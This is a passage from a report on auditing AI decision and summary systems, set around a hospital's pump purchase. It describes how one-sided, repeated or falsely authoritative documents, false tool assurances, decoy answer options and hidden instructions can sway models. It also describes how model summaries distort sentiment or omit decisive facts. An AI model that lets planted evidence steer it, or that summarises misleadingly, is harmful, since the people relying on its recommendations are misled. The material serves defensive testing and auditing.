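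The main experiment first recorded a model's answer without evidence, then gave the model up to ten documents opposing that answer. In one version the documents came from different sources, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often four models changed their answers, along with the rate for the full set of questions, which generally had documents on both sides.

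| Model | General rate, all questions | Different documents, all opposed to the model's answer | Paraphrases of one opposing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% |

The models were far more likely to change their answers when they were given only one side of the evidence, which suggests that omission can have a powerful effect. The comparison is rough, because the one-sided tests used a sample of 200 questions and gave models up to ten opportunities to change their answers.

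Paraphrases changed more answers than independent documents did, by 6 to 12 percentage points. But this difference may overstate the effect of repetition. About three quarters of the GroupQA documents are weak by the dataset's ratings, and GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them clearer than the original web pages. A fairer test would paraphrase the independent documents as well.

With only one or two documents, different sources changed Llama-3.1-70B's answers more often than paraphrases did, but paraphrases overtook them as the number of documents grew. Among the answers that changed, the change took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. In the hospital's case, one new independent report might have more effect than one copy, but many copies could have more effect than the same number of independent reports.

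Copies had less effect when a model started with one document on each side. It changed its answer less often, and Llama-3.1-70B gave different documents more weight than paraphrases, though smaller models still sometimes responded more to paraphrases. Removing near-duplicates and retrieving evidence for both suppliers are therefore sensible precautions, although the second can't help if all the available evidence comes from one side.

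The order of the evidence mattered less. With one document on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting document came first. Usman's test with posts about remote work found no significant effect of order, but some of the models in *BiasBusters* favoured whichever tool came first. An auditor can easily check for order effects by running each question with the documents in several orders.

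Asking the model which evidence determined its answer is not reliable enough for an audit. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would affect its answer most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. The model's answer was correct for only 26% of 200 questions, though this is better than the roughly 11% expected from guessing at random among nine documents.

Changing a description can affect models in ways that are harder to predict. Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Bias Beware* that cognitive biases make models' product recommendations highly unpredictable. So an auditor who finds flattering language about supplier A shouldn't assume it helped A.

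### Distorted summaries without a manipulator

Models also reframe evidence when they summarise it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the study of interviews and product reviews described in the first section. It reports that summaries changed the source's sentiment in 26.42% of cases and favoured early material in 10.12%.

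The earlier version, with four models, reported 21.86% and 5.94%. The increase comes entirely from two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which Alessa and colleagues added after a reviewer asked for them. The table combines the original results with the figures they gave their reviewers.

| | Average of the four original models | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews: changed sentiment | 23.8% | 45.9% | 41.9% |
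| Reviews: changed sentiment | 20.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Interviews: favoured early material | 5.0% | 13.0% | 17.6% |
| Reviews: favoured early material | 6.9% | 19.6% | 23.7% |

The newer models did worse on every measure, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade will solve the problem. However, these models lag well behind today's leading systems.

Some of the measured changes in sentiment may be labelling errors by GPT-4o-mini, whose labels matched customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of faithful summaries would appear to have changed sentiment. The errors are probably correlated, since a confusing review is likely to have a confusing summary, so the true figure should be lower. But three of the four original models had measured sentiment-change rates of only 14.5% to 16% on reviews, so the study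 needed a baseline, such as the rate for summaries that people had judged faithful.

The measure of early material also has problems. Alessa and colleagues compared each summary with the three thirds of its source, and counted it as favouring early material if

similarity to the first third > similarity to the middle third + 0.05

This measure ignores the final third. The researchers chose the 0.05 threshold as a rule of thumb. They also tried a method that made Llama-3-8B give each third of a review an equal share of the summary. With this method, the share of summaries that favoured early material rose from 7.0% to 15.1%, which suggests that the measure captures something other than how much space each part received. For example, people may state their main point at the start of a review and repeat it later.

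The same test casts doubt on the common remedy of telling a model to be unbiased. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser and not to omit any part of the text or alter its sentiment, the rate of changed sentiment rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the rate for early material rose to 22.9%. Making the model less likely to use negative words reduced the rate of changed sentiment to 13.6%, but a hospital should be wary of that method because it could weaken the description of a safety recall.

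### What the summaries did to buyers

In an experiment added to the published study, participants chose to buy a product about 84% of the time after reading a model's summary of a review, compared with 52% after reading the original. The study describes them as "32% more likely" to buy after reading the summary, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

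UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people took part in the study, which covered products including headsets, headlamps and radios. The researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes in framing, and Alessa and colleagues report that in every one, a model had made a neutral or negative review sound positive. The summaries raised the price that participants were willing to pay by 4.5%.

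This is good evidence that a badly distorted summary can influence a purchase, but the 32-point effect doesn't apply to summaries in general. Among the four original models, only about 4% of review summaries changed from neutral or negative to positive. The experiment didn't test the most common change, from positive to neutral, which would probably make people less likely to buy.

Evidence from real shopping sites may point in the other direction. Quan's *Soft Deception by Design* reports that AI-generated review summaries on one platform systematically inflated sentiment. Both findings can be true, because a platform's summaries may combine many reviews and the platform has an interest in sales. The hospital's auditor would have to measure the direction of any distortion in the hospital's own system.

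The experiment's design leaves some uncertainty about how much of the effect came from framing. A summary is also shorter and tidier than a review, and people might prefer a product partly because its description is easier to read. A third condition, with a summary that kept the original tone, would separate the effects of framing and summarising. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If so, the 52% baseline is close to chance, and the original reviews gave participants little reason to favour either product. A reframed summary might have less influence on someone who already had a strong preference.

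If the two conditions were the same size, the reported chi-squared value of 78 implies roughly 660 choices, or nine or ten per person. The test treats each person's choices as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. But the 32-point gap is probably too large for this to explain.

### Compression and misleading selection

One objection is that all summaries involve selection. A reviewer of the study by Alessa and colleagues argued that highlighting some parts of a text or slightly changing its tone may be reasonable editorial judgement. The reviewer also pointed out that the study had no comparison with human summarisers, who make similar choices.

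The researchers replied that they had chosen texts where such judgement shouldn't broadly apply. They argued that a summary of a review should keep the customer's opinion, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The paper's editor accepted the argument for reviews but not for interviews, because there would be no point in summarising an interview if every part mattered equally. This seems right, so changes in tone or coverage can't by themselves define a misleading summary.

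A better standard is whether the summary leads the reader to the same decision as the full evidence would. The auditor can state the reader's decision rule in advance, then apply it to the summary and to all the evidence. If the resulting choices differ, the summary has misled the reader, intentionally or not, rather than just compressed the evidence.

In the ten-report example, a summary with three reports for B and two for A gives B a 60% chance of being better. The officer is less confident than the full evidence would justify but still chooses B, so the compression is acceptable. A summary with four reports for A and one for B reverses the choice. Lack of space does not justify that selection, because one sentence stating that six of ten equally reliable reports favour B would give the officer all the information needed for the calculation.

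Equal coverage doesn't meet this standard either. If nine of the ten reports favoured B, the full evidence would give B a 96% chance of being better. A summary with one report for each supplier would look balanced, but it would reduce this to 50% and hide nearly everything the hospitals had learned.

A summary that changes one decision still doesn't show that the system favours a supplier. Suppose software picks five of the ten reports at random. In 66 of the 252 possible selections (26%), more reports support A than B, even though the full set favours B. These selections would mislead the officer, but random selection doesn't favour either supplier. It would also sometimes mislead an officer whose full evidence favoured A. To establish systematic bias, the auditor has to show across many cases that the errors tend to benefit the same supplier. The auditor can test this directly with mirrored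 evidence sets, which match in size, strength and tone but favour opposite options.

The standard is harder to apply when readers have different needs. A nurse may care most about alarms and a finance officer about cost, so the same summary could be adequate for the nurse's decision and misleading for the finance officer's. The auditor therefore has to name the decision and the reader. Evidence also differs in importance. Under the hospital's rule, one unresolved safety recall could rule out a supplier regardless of the results in the ten trial reports, so omitting it would be misleading even if the rest of the summary were balanced.

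A review in Alessa and colleagues' study shows why it is better to judge a summary by the decision it supports than by its tone. A customer praises a tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage, connection and battery, and finally decides to return it. GPT-3.5-turbo summarized the review, and GPT-4o-mini classified the original as neutral and the summary as negative, so the study counted this as a change in framing. ScienceBlog thought the same summary made the complaints sound minor. But the summary reports that the customer is returning the tablet. A version that kept the review's mixed tone but left out the return would have passed the sentiment test and been worse for anyone deciding whether to buy the tablet.

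## Testing a system with mirrored evidence sets

An auditor can test whether the choice of documents controls a recommendation by giving the system two mirrored evidence sets and comparing its decisions. Usman calls this a counterfactual evidence audit. It requires only the system's inputs and outputs, so an outsider can run it on any system that accepts supplied documents.

### The procedure

For the hospital, the audit would have six steps:

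1. List the important decisions the system will make, and give each one a fixed question with ordered options. For the pump purchase, these could be "buy from A" (scored 0), "split the order" (1) and "buy from B" (2).
2. Build pairs of small mirrored sets from the kinds of document the system will really read.
3. Ask each question without any documents, to record a baseline.
4. Ask it again with each set in a pair, in separate conversations, and calculate the average difference.
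5. Flag every decision where the average difference is at least 0.20 in either direction.
6. Run the full system, with its usual number of documents, on the flagged decisions and on a sample of the others.

The average difference is

Δ = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (decision with the set favouring A − decision with the set favouring B)

where n is the number of pairs and Σ means adding up the differences for all of them. A system that follows the evidence gets a negative Δ, because A has the lower score. At −2, the selected documents decide every purchase. At 0, both sets lead to the same average decision, and a positive value means that the system moves against the evidence.

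The table shows five invented pairs.

| Pair | No documents | Set favouring A | Set favouring B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

The differences add up to −2, so Δ is −2 ÷ 5 = −0.4 and the auditor flags the decision. Only the documents favouring A moved the average from its baseline of 1.4. Five pairs would be far too few for a real audit, because a single changed answer can move Δ by 0.2 or 0.4.

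### How well five documents predicted the effect of 45

Usman tested the method on six decisions about remote work, such as where employees should work and how to judge their performance. Each had office-centred, mixed and remote-centred options. He developed the protocol with four families of open-weight models, then tested it on three others: LFM2.5, Granite 4 and Apertus. This gave 18 combinations of model and decision, each with 20 pairs of evidence sets.

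In the short test, each set contained five posts. In the full test, the model read 45 different posts in nine batches, with 35 favouring one side and 10 neutral. It reacted to each post as if using a social media feed, then made the decision. The prediction was that Δ would be the same in both tests.

The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.855, where 1 would mean that both put the 18 combinations in the same order. The average prediction error was 0.167, compared with 0.436 for predicting no effect. Some decisions might be easier to influence in every model, so Usman also predicted each result from the average for the four development models. That gave an error of 0.369, which suggests that the short test detected real differences between models. But an error of 0.167 is still large for a method that flags decisions at 0.20.

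| Model and decision | Predicted from 5 posts | Observed with 45 others | Result of the 0.20 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4, work policy | −0.95 | −1.00 | Correct flag |
| LFM2.5, office investment | +0.20 | −0.30 | Flag, but wrong direction |
| Apertus, team design | −0.05 | −0.35 | Missed |
| Apertus, performance | +0.05 | +0.35 | Missed |

The rule produced nine true positives, five true negatives, no false positives and four false negatives. One of the true positives is the LFM2.5 result in the table, which counts because the rule ignores direction. Only five combinations could have produced a false positive, so the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 50%.

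The misses matter more to the hospital. Four of the nine combinations that passed the short test shifted by at least 0.20 in the full test, so an auditor who stopped after a pass would have been wrong almost half the time.

### Selection, order and presentation

In the test described in the first section, Usman found that the mix of posts changed Llama 3.2-3B's recommendations but their order had no significant effect. Mirrored sets of 40 one-sided and 10 neutral posts gave a Δ of −0.68 (95% confidence interval −0.80 to −0.54), while two orders of the same balanced set gave a Δ of −0.06 (−0.14 to 0).

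The order of documents can still matter in other systems. Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (*Beyond Binary Audits*, 2026) gave four models retrieved passages from medical guidelines and asked whether to prescribe an opioid to patients recovering from surgery. With the passages in reverse order, three models were still at least 97.5% accurate, but GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 86%. The auditor should therefore randomise the order within each set, and use the same arrangement of document types for both sets in a pair.

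A hospital's system wouldn't normally scroll through a feed, so Usman also presented the same 45 posts as one retrieved dossier. Across seven model families, those most influenced by the feed also tended to be most influenced by the dossier (correlation 0.750, p = 0.033). Results from the five-post test, which used the feed format, had a correlation of 0.631 with the dossier results, which was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.071).

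Given the 0.071 result, the hospital should run the five-document sets through its own software instead of relying on results from a feed. The result covers only seven models, too few to show that the short test fails for retrieval systems.

### Larger agents

Most models in the seven families were small, with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters. Usman separately tested three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) in OpenAI's agent software Codex. The short test still ranked the combinations well (correlation 0.951), but the full effects were much smaller. The largest was −0.40, and none was significant after the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study runs many tests.

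These null results don't show that the agents are robust, as Usman acknowledges, and the design had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. For Sol's −0.40 on performance policy, the published figures are consistent with eight of the 20 pairs moving one step with the evidence and none moving against it. The probability of eight changes all going the same way by chance is 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.008. Correcting for 18 tests multiplies this by 18, to about 0.14. The first effect to reach significance needed at least ten pairs to move, and therefore a Δ of at least 0.50 in magnitude.

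The GPT-5.6 results also cast doubt on the 0.20 threshold. It would have flagged at least 17 of the 18 combinations, but only three shifted by 0.20 or more in the full test. A hospital that uses a leading model should therefore run several full tests before choosing its own threshold.

### Evidence from other topics

Usman's results come from one researcher, one topic and model-written posts. The three fixed options also hide hedged answers and refusals. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) address some of these limits in *MillStone*, a comparable study that tested models on up to 107 contested US issues, using human-written arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They gave nine models no arguments, arguments for one side, a 3:1 mix or a balanced mix. They asked each question in six neutral wordings, ran each version 15 times and randomised the order of the arguments.

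All nine models changed their position on many issues. Even one opposing argument could have a large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. With one favourable argument added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. The hospital's audit should include sets with a 4:1 split as well as one-sided sets, because a system might do badly when all five documents support A but recover when one of them supports B.

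The study also shows why the baseline, meaning the models' answers without any arguments, matters. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model gave the same baseline answer at least 95% of the time, so further evidence for that answer could hardly move it. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of baseline runs, but its refusals disappeared when it received arguments, even balanced ones. An auditor who discarded refusals would be comparing all the runs with arguments to a baseline built from a few unusual runs.

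These models are from 2025 or earlier. The study is good evidence that one-sided selection of evidence can work outside remote-work policy, but it can't show whether the models' answers got worse, because most of the issues are matters of opinion.

### Matching the sets

Usman drew his sets from 100 posts, 20 at each of five positions from strongly pro-office to strongly pro-remote. Each group of 20 contained five calm, five measured, five heated and five inflammatory posts. The labels came from the process that generated the posts, and nobody independently checked whether opposing posts were equally persuasive.

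The hospital could get a closer match by writing one set of documents and swapping the suppliers' names to make the other. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, used a similar method with medical evidence. They had GPT-5-mini replace a treatment's name throughout a question and its trial reports, then checked samples by hand for any it had missed. The hospital should use invented suppliers, since a model may already be biased for or against real ones, and should also swap details such as product codes that could identify the original supplier.

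Name-swapping doesn't work for genuine documents about real suppliers, so the auditor has to match those documents by their features, including their source. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the same false claim influenced models more when it came from a more credible source, and a result from a lookup tool was particularly influential.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that the authority, format and number of misleading documents given to Gemini Deep Research strongly affected how often it adopted their false conclusion. The agent did so 54% of the time when the sources had high authority and 8% when they had low authority. The rate was 54% for documents written like academic papers and 28% for social media posts. It rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, and stayed at about that level with four or five.

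If one supplier's set contains two notices from a regulator and three forum posts, the other supplier's set should contain the same mix. The auditor can hide the supplier names and ask several purchasing officers to rate how strongly each document supports its supplier. If the ratings for two matching documents clearly differ, the auditor should replace one of them.

A few pairs with decisive evidence, such as an unresolved safety recall for one supplier, are also worth adding. Under the hospital's rule, Δ for these pairs should be close to −2. If it is near zero, the system is ignoring its documents, so a small Δ on the other pairs would not be reassuring.

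### A separate score for each direction

A single Δ can hide that a system checks one kind of claim but accepts another without checking it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found such a difference when language models looked for security flaws in code with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others contained a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

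Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the code. They measured how far verdicts moved towards the false claim:

assurance shift = P("safe" | false assurance) − P("safe" | true notes)

alarm shift = P("vulnerable" | false alarm) − P("vulnerable" | true notes)

In a replication with seven previously untested models, the average assurance shift was 0.11, so false assurances misled the models. The average alarm shift was −0.06, which means false alarms moved the models slightly in the opposite direction from the one intended. The difference between the two shifts averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

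One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check every claim separately, it refuted 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances. This suggests that it could usually detect both kinds of error but was less likely to look for one when a note called the code safe.

Code auditing differs greatly from purchasing, so the same asymmetry may not appear at the hospital. The auditor can test for it by including false statements that supplier A's recall has ended and false statements that supplier B has a recall. The auditor should report each shift separately and measure it against results with true documents of the same kind, not against the baseline without documents.

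### How many pairs to use

The number of pairs depends on how much the differences vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given shift at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

n = 7.84 × σ² ÷ δ²

pairs, where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the smallest shift worth detecting. Usman's confidence intervals imply a σ of about 0.46 for Apertus on team design and 0.91 for LFM2.5 on performance. Detecting a shift of 0.20 would therefore take about 40 pairs in the Apertus case and 160 in the LFM2.5 case. With 20 pairs, he had an 80% chance of detecting only shifts of about 0.29 and 0.57.

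The hospital doesn't know σ in advance, so it could run 20 pairs as a pilot, calculate σ and then choose the final number of pairs. If the audit covers six decisions and corrects for six tests, it needs about 50% more pairs.

Each new pair should contain new documents where possible, because rerunning one pair doesn't show how the system would respond to other evidence. Usman drew all his pairs from one pool, so many posts must have appeared in several pairs. His results are therefore a less reliable guide to other documents than if he had used the same number of pairs with no shared posts.

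### Repeating the test after a change

A new model, system prompt or search method can change how the system responds to evidence, so the auditor should repeat the test after any of these changes. This requires saved copies of the questions, documents, settings and answers. The auditor can rerun the old pairs to compare the results directly, and add new pairs in case the system has been tuned to pass the old ones.

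Results can differ between samples even when the model stays the same. False assurances lowered qwen-plus's accuracy by 1 percentage point on Liu and Gao's first set of code and by 11 points on a later set. Detecting a change in Δ between two audits can take up to twice as many pairs as detecting a shift of the same size in one audit, because both results contain random error.

### Warnings given to the model

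Warning the model about biased evidence may do little to reduce a large Δ. Usman tested a warning, placed before the dossier, which said that an untrusted ranking system might have overrepresented one viewpoint and told the models to judge each claim on its merits. Averaged over seven models, the warning reduced the effect of selection by 0.025, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.281). The effect fell by 0.175 for OLMo 3 but rose slightly for Granite 4.

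This is unsurprising if every document in the set is reasonable on its own, because judging each claim on its merits doesn't help a model that never receives the claims on the other side. The experiment also didn't test the warning with balanced evidence, so it can't show whether warnings make models discount a fair dossier.

Mo and colleagues made such a comparison by replacing the real treatments in reports of medical trials with invented words, unrelated medicines, objects such as bowling balls or toxic substances such as mustard gas. A prompt that encouraged scepticism made models answer "Uncertain" more often. But in all nine models, the average rate of such answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the substituted treatments than for the real ones, so the prompt barely helped the models recognise absurd evidence.

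Warnings can also look effective because researchers choose the best of several versions and test it on the same cases they used to choose it. Liu and Gao tried four ways of presenting their notes. Rewording assurances as claims to verify worked best, raising accuracy with false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new code, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30). The hospital should therefore develop a warning on one group of evidence sets and test the final version once on another.

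Checking claims in a separate step worked better. A second call to the model compared each note with the code, and the auditing model then received a list of the claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy with false assurances from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002) without reducing its accuracy with true notes. Qwen-plus's accuracy with false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. The warnings Wan and colleagues tested on fabricated evidence also came from a separate step and addressed each item individually.

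The hospital could use a separate check to catch a false claim that a recall has ended. That check wouldn't catch one-sided selection, because every document might pass it. To address one-sided selection, the operator could make the system search separately for evidence about each supplier, then rerun the mirrored test to see whether full runs become more stable.

### Changing the answer options

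Whoever writes the list of possible answers can also influence a decision, even if the evidence stays the same. Roy and colleagues tested this with ten descriptions of patients who needed an opioid after surgery, varying each across eight combinations of race and gender. The models first chose between a one-week and a four-week supply. The researchers then added a two-week supply and "None of the above" as options. The expert answer was always one week.

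| Model | Accuracy without guidelines, two options → four | Accuracy with guidelines, two options → four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% → 10% | 96% → 56% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% → 68% | 95% → 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% → 59% | 95% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% → 0% | 88% → 63% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 21 percentage points without guidelines and 14 with them. The 14-point average is misleading because two models lost a great deal of accuracy with guidelines while the other two gained slightly. An operator therefore can't assume good reference documents will protect its own model.

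A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the extra options distorted the model's judgement. A physician who thinks two weeks is best might choose one week when the only alternative is four, then choose two weeks when it becomes available. These choices are consistent. The physician disagrees with the expert in both cases, but the two-option test doesn't reveal it.

Roy and colleagues partly addressed this by changing the middle option from two weeks to three in a larger group of cases, which had added risk factors and no expert answers. The share of decisions for the middle option fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, so its content mattered. But GPT-4o-mini without guidelines chose it 89.7% of the time at two weeks and 87.3% at three, which looks more like a preference for the middle.

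The study's design makes it hard to generalise from the size of these effects. Because the right answer was always one week, a model that always chose the lowest dose would get a perfect score. The researchers also ran each prompt only once and never changed the order of the options.

When researchers added compromise options to two-way moral dilemmas in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people and most models chose those options most often. A hospital officer might sensibly split an order between two suppliers, so the auditor shouldn't count every move to a new option as an error.

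A change in the balance between the original options is a better sign of distortion. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) measured this by adding one option at a time and comparing the changes with the random variation between identical calls. On one set of questions, the top choice changed in 15% of cases when the new option was a reworded copy of an existing one, and in 5–6% when it was not a copy. On closely contested questions, these rates were 31% and 14–16%.

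An added option that resembled a wrong answer took support away from that answer. If the same happened in a purchase, a vendor could help supplier A by listing two nearly identical offers from supplier B. The two offers would split B's support, and A could come first without gaining any.

To test for this, the hospital's auditor would keep the documents fixed and ask the question with different lists of options, in random order. Suppose the system chooses A in 60 of 100 runs and B in 40. When "split the order" is added as an option, it chooses A in 30, B in 40 and the split in 30. Among the runs that name a single supplier, A's share has fallen from 60% to 43% (30 of 70), so the new option has put B ahead of A. The auditor should also repeat the original version to find out how much A's share varies by chance.

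### Susceptibility and exploitation

A large Δ shows that biased selection could change the hospital's decisions, but not that anyone is selecting documents unfairly. A highly susceptible system might still receive a fair sample of the evidence every day. A smaller Δ doesn't rule out unfair selection either, because a vendor that earns commission from supplier A might be providing a skewed sample.

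To look for exploitation, the auditor needs the evidence sets from real purchases. If the document store holds equal numbers of relevant reports for A and B, but 70% of the reports that reach the model favour A, the auditor needs to find out why the search step favours A. The cause could be a deliberate ranking rule, or A's reports might match the wording of the officers' questions better.

Mirrored sets can also miss a constant preference, because it cancels when the auditor subtracts one decision from the other. If a hidden instruction lowers every score by 0.5 and no score reaches the bottom of the scale, Δ stays the same. A system that always recommends A gets a Δ of zero, so it looks completely robust.

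An auditor can detect such a preference by comparing the averages for the two sets. If the sets differ only in swapped names, an impartial system's averages should be equally far from the midpoint of 1, on opposite sides. A system that always recommends A has averages of 0 and 0. In the invented example above, the averages were 1.0 and 1.4, which would suggest a slight preference for B if this imbalance persisted over enough pairs. The auditor could then use the paired prompt test to check whether an instruction causes it.

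## Checking an answer against its sources for omissions and changed emphasis

A mirrored test measures how a system tends to respond to evidence, but the purchasing officer also has to decide whether to trust a specific summary. The usual check is to follow its citations and confirm that each source supports the sentence that cites it. This check can't detect omissions, because every sentence can be accurate while the fact that should decide the purchase is missing.

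### Citation precision and evidence coverage

Checking citations measures citation precision. To detect omissions, the auditor also needs to measure evidence coverage:

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations in the answer

evidence coverage = relevant source facts that the answer reports ÷ all relevant facts in the sources

An audit report should state its definitions, because researchers have many ways of measuring how well sources support an answer. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on linking a model's text to evidence and counted 300 evaluation metrics. Citations referred to whole documents in 43% of the papers and to paragraphs in 40%, so a reader often has to search for the supporting sentence.

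Suppose the evidence set for the pump purchase contains ten relevant facts. Under the hospital's rule, only five-year cost and unresolved safety recalls matter, so four of the facts are decisive.

| Fact in the sources | Decisive under the hospital's rule | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A's pumps cost $410,000 over five years | Yes | Yes |
| B's pumps cost $440,000 over five years | Yes | Yes |
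| A has an unresolved recall for a battery fault | Yes | No |
| B has no unresolved recall | Yes | No |
| A delivered 18 of its last 20 orders on time | No | Yes |
| B delivered 17 of its last 20 orders on time | No | No |
| Nurses found A's screen easy to read | No | Yes |
| Nurses found B's screen easy to read | No | No |
| A's warranty lasts three years | No | Yes |
| B's warranty lasts three years | No | No |

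The answer includes five of these facts, cites each one correctly and recommends A. Its citation precision is 5 ÷ 5 = 100%, but its evidence coverage is 5 ÷ 10 = 50%. The recommendation is wrong because the recall rules A out. The answer also makes A look better on delivery, screens and warranty by giving only A's records, although the options' records are nearly identical.

A short answer has to leave something out, so coverage of 50% isn't necessarily a fault. If the answer had included A's recall instead of its warranty, coverage would still have been 50%, but the officer would have known to reject A. So the auditor should report coverage of the decisive facts separately (2 of 4 here) and name the missing ones.

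### Working from the sources to the answer

To find omissions, the auditor starts with the sources:

1. State the decision rule and list the facts that bear on it, before reading the answer.
2. Rate the importance of each fact against a written standard.
3. Read the answer and mark each fact as stated, partly stated or absent.
4. For each fact that survives, compare its strength, certainty and sentiment with the source.

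An auditor who reads the answer before listing the topics that matter may assume that the answer already covers them. A fluent paragraph about cost and delivery, for example, won't prompt the auditor to think of recalls. Ideally, two people would each make a list and compare them.

A human expert's summary is not a safe substitute for this list. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections of medical consultations with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. In the collection with the higher average, missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies of all grades. An auditor who used such notes as the standard would overlook whatever the clinician had left out.

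Step 4 looks for changes that leave a fact in the answer but alter its effect on the reader. The hospital's auditor might find these:

| Comparison | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The fault stopped 30 of 200 pumps | The fault affected some pumps |
| Certainty | The supplier hopes to fix the fault by June | The supplier will fix the fault by June |
| Sentiment | Staff found the alarm adequate | Staff liked the alarm |

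Fox and colleagues found the same kind of change in certainty in the clinicians' notes. One transcript has "i think you've got a little contusion", which the note recorded as a definite diagnosis. In the team's companion audit of three commercial note-writing products, two described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, presenting the patient's account as a doctor's findings, which a later reader would probably give more weight.

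Alessa and colleagues showed that summaries often change sentiment, but a change in tone matters less than one that alters the decision. The auditor should hide the suppliers' names from the people who make these comparisons, then record which supplier each change helps. If eight of nine changes help A, chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.04 if the changes are independent). Changes within one answer may share a cause, so a count across many answers is better evidence of bias. The auditor should also note where each decisive fact appears, since a recall in a footnote may have little effect on a busy reader.

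### Why model judges miss omissions

Checking every answer by hand would take too long, so operators often use a model judge, a second language model that reads the sources and the answer and reports problems. In their main experiment, published in August 2026, Fox and colleagues found that judges detect wrong content much better than missing content. The researchers work at Composo, which uses one of the tested judges in its own evaluations.

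They built 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations. One note in each pair was complete when checked against a list of facts from the transcript, and the other was the same note with a single planted error. The main evaluation used 293 pairs with a missing fact and 202 with an added or altered one. Attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed 44% of the time, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

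Eight versions of a judge then assessed the notes. They differed in whether the prompt mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The measure was

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

so a judge that guesses gets 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even these scores overstate how useful the judges would be, because a hospital checking one summary has no complete version to compare it with. On single notes, the two versions that gave yes-or-no verdicts and looked for missing information flagged 40–42% of incomplete notes, but also 32% of complete ones.

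Better instructions helped very little. Explicitly telling Composo's own judge to report omissions raised its paired discrimination from 0.505 to 0.556. Fox and colleagues suggest that judges miss omissions because a missing fact leaves no text to examine. People may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing draft messages to patients caught both at about the same rate, though only a quarter to a third of each.

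### Listing the facts first

The researchers then had software follow the source-first order. One step listed the facts in the transcript without access to the note, and a later step marked each fact as present or absent in the note. On 131 omission pairs set aside for testing, paired discrimination averaged 0.786, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 in three runs of the best ordinary judge. Giving an ordinary judge a similar list but still asking for one overall score raised its result from 0.570 to 0.634, about a third of the way to 0.786. The rest of the gain came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact.

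The table compares three methods on the full evaluation set. The pipeline in the table also grades the importance of each fact and flags a note if any critical fact is missing. Optimisation software wrote the single prompt, which tells a model to list and check the facts in one call and lets it reason.

| Method | Paired discrimination, missing facts | Paired discrimination, added or altered facts | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
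|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-list pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single list-and-check prompt | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

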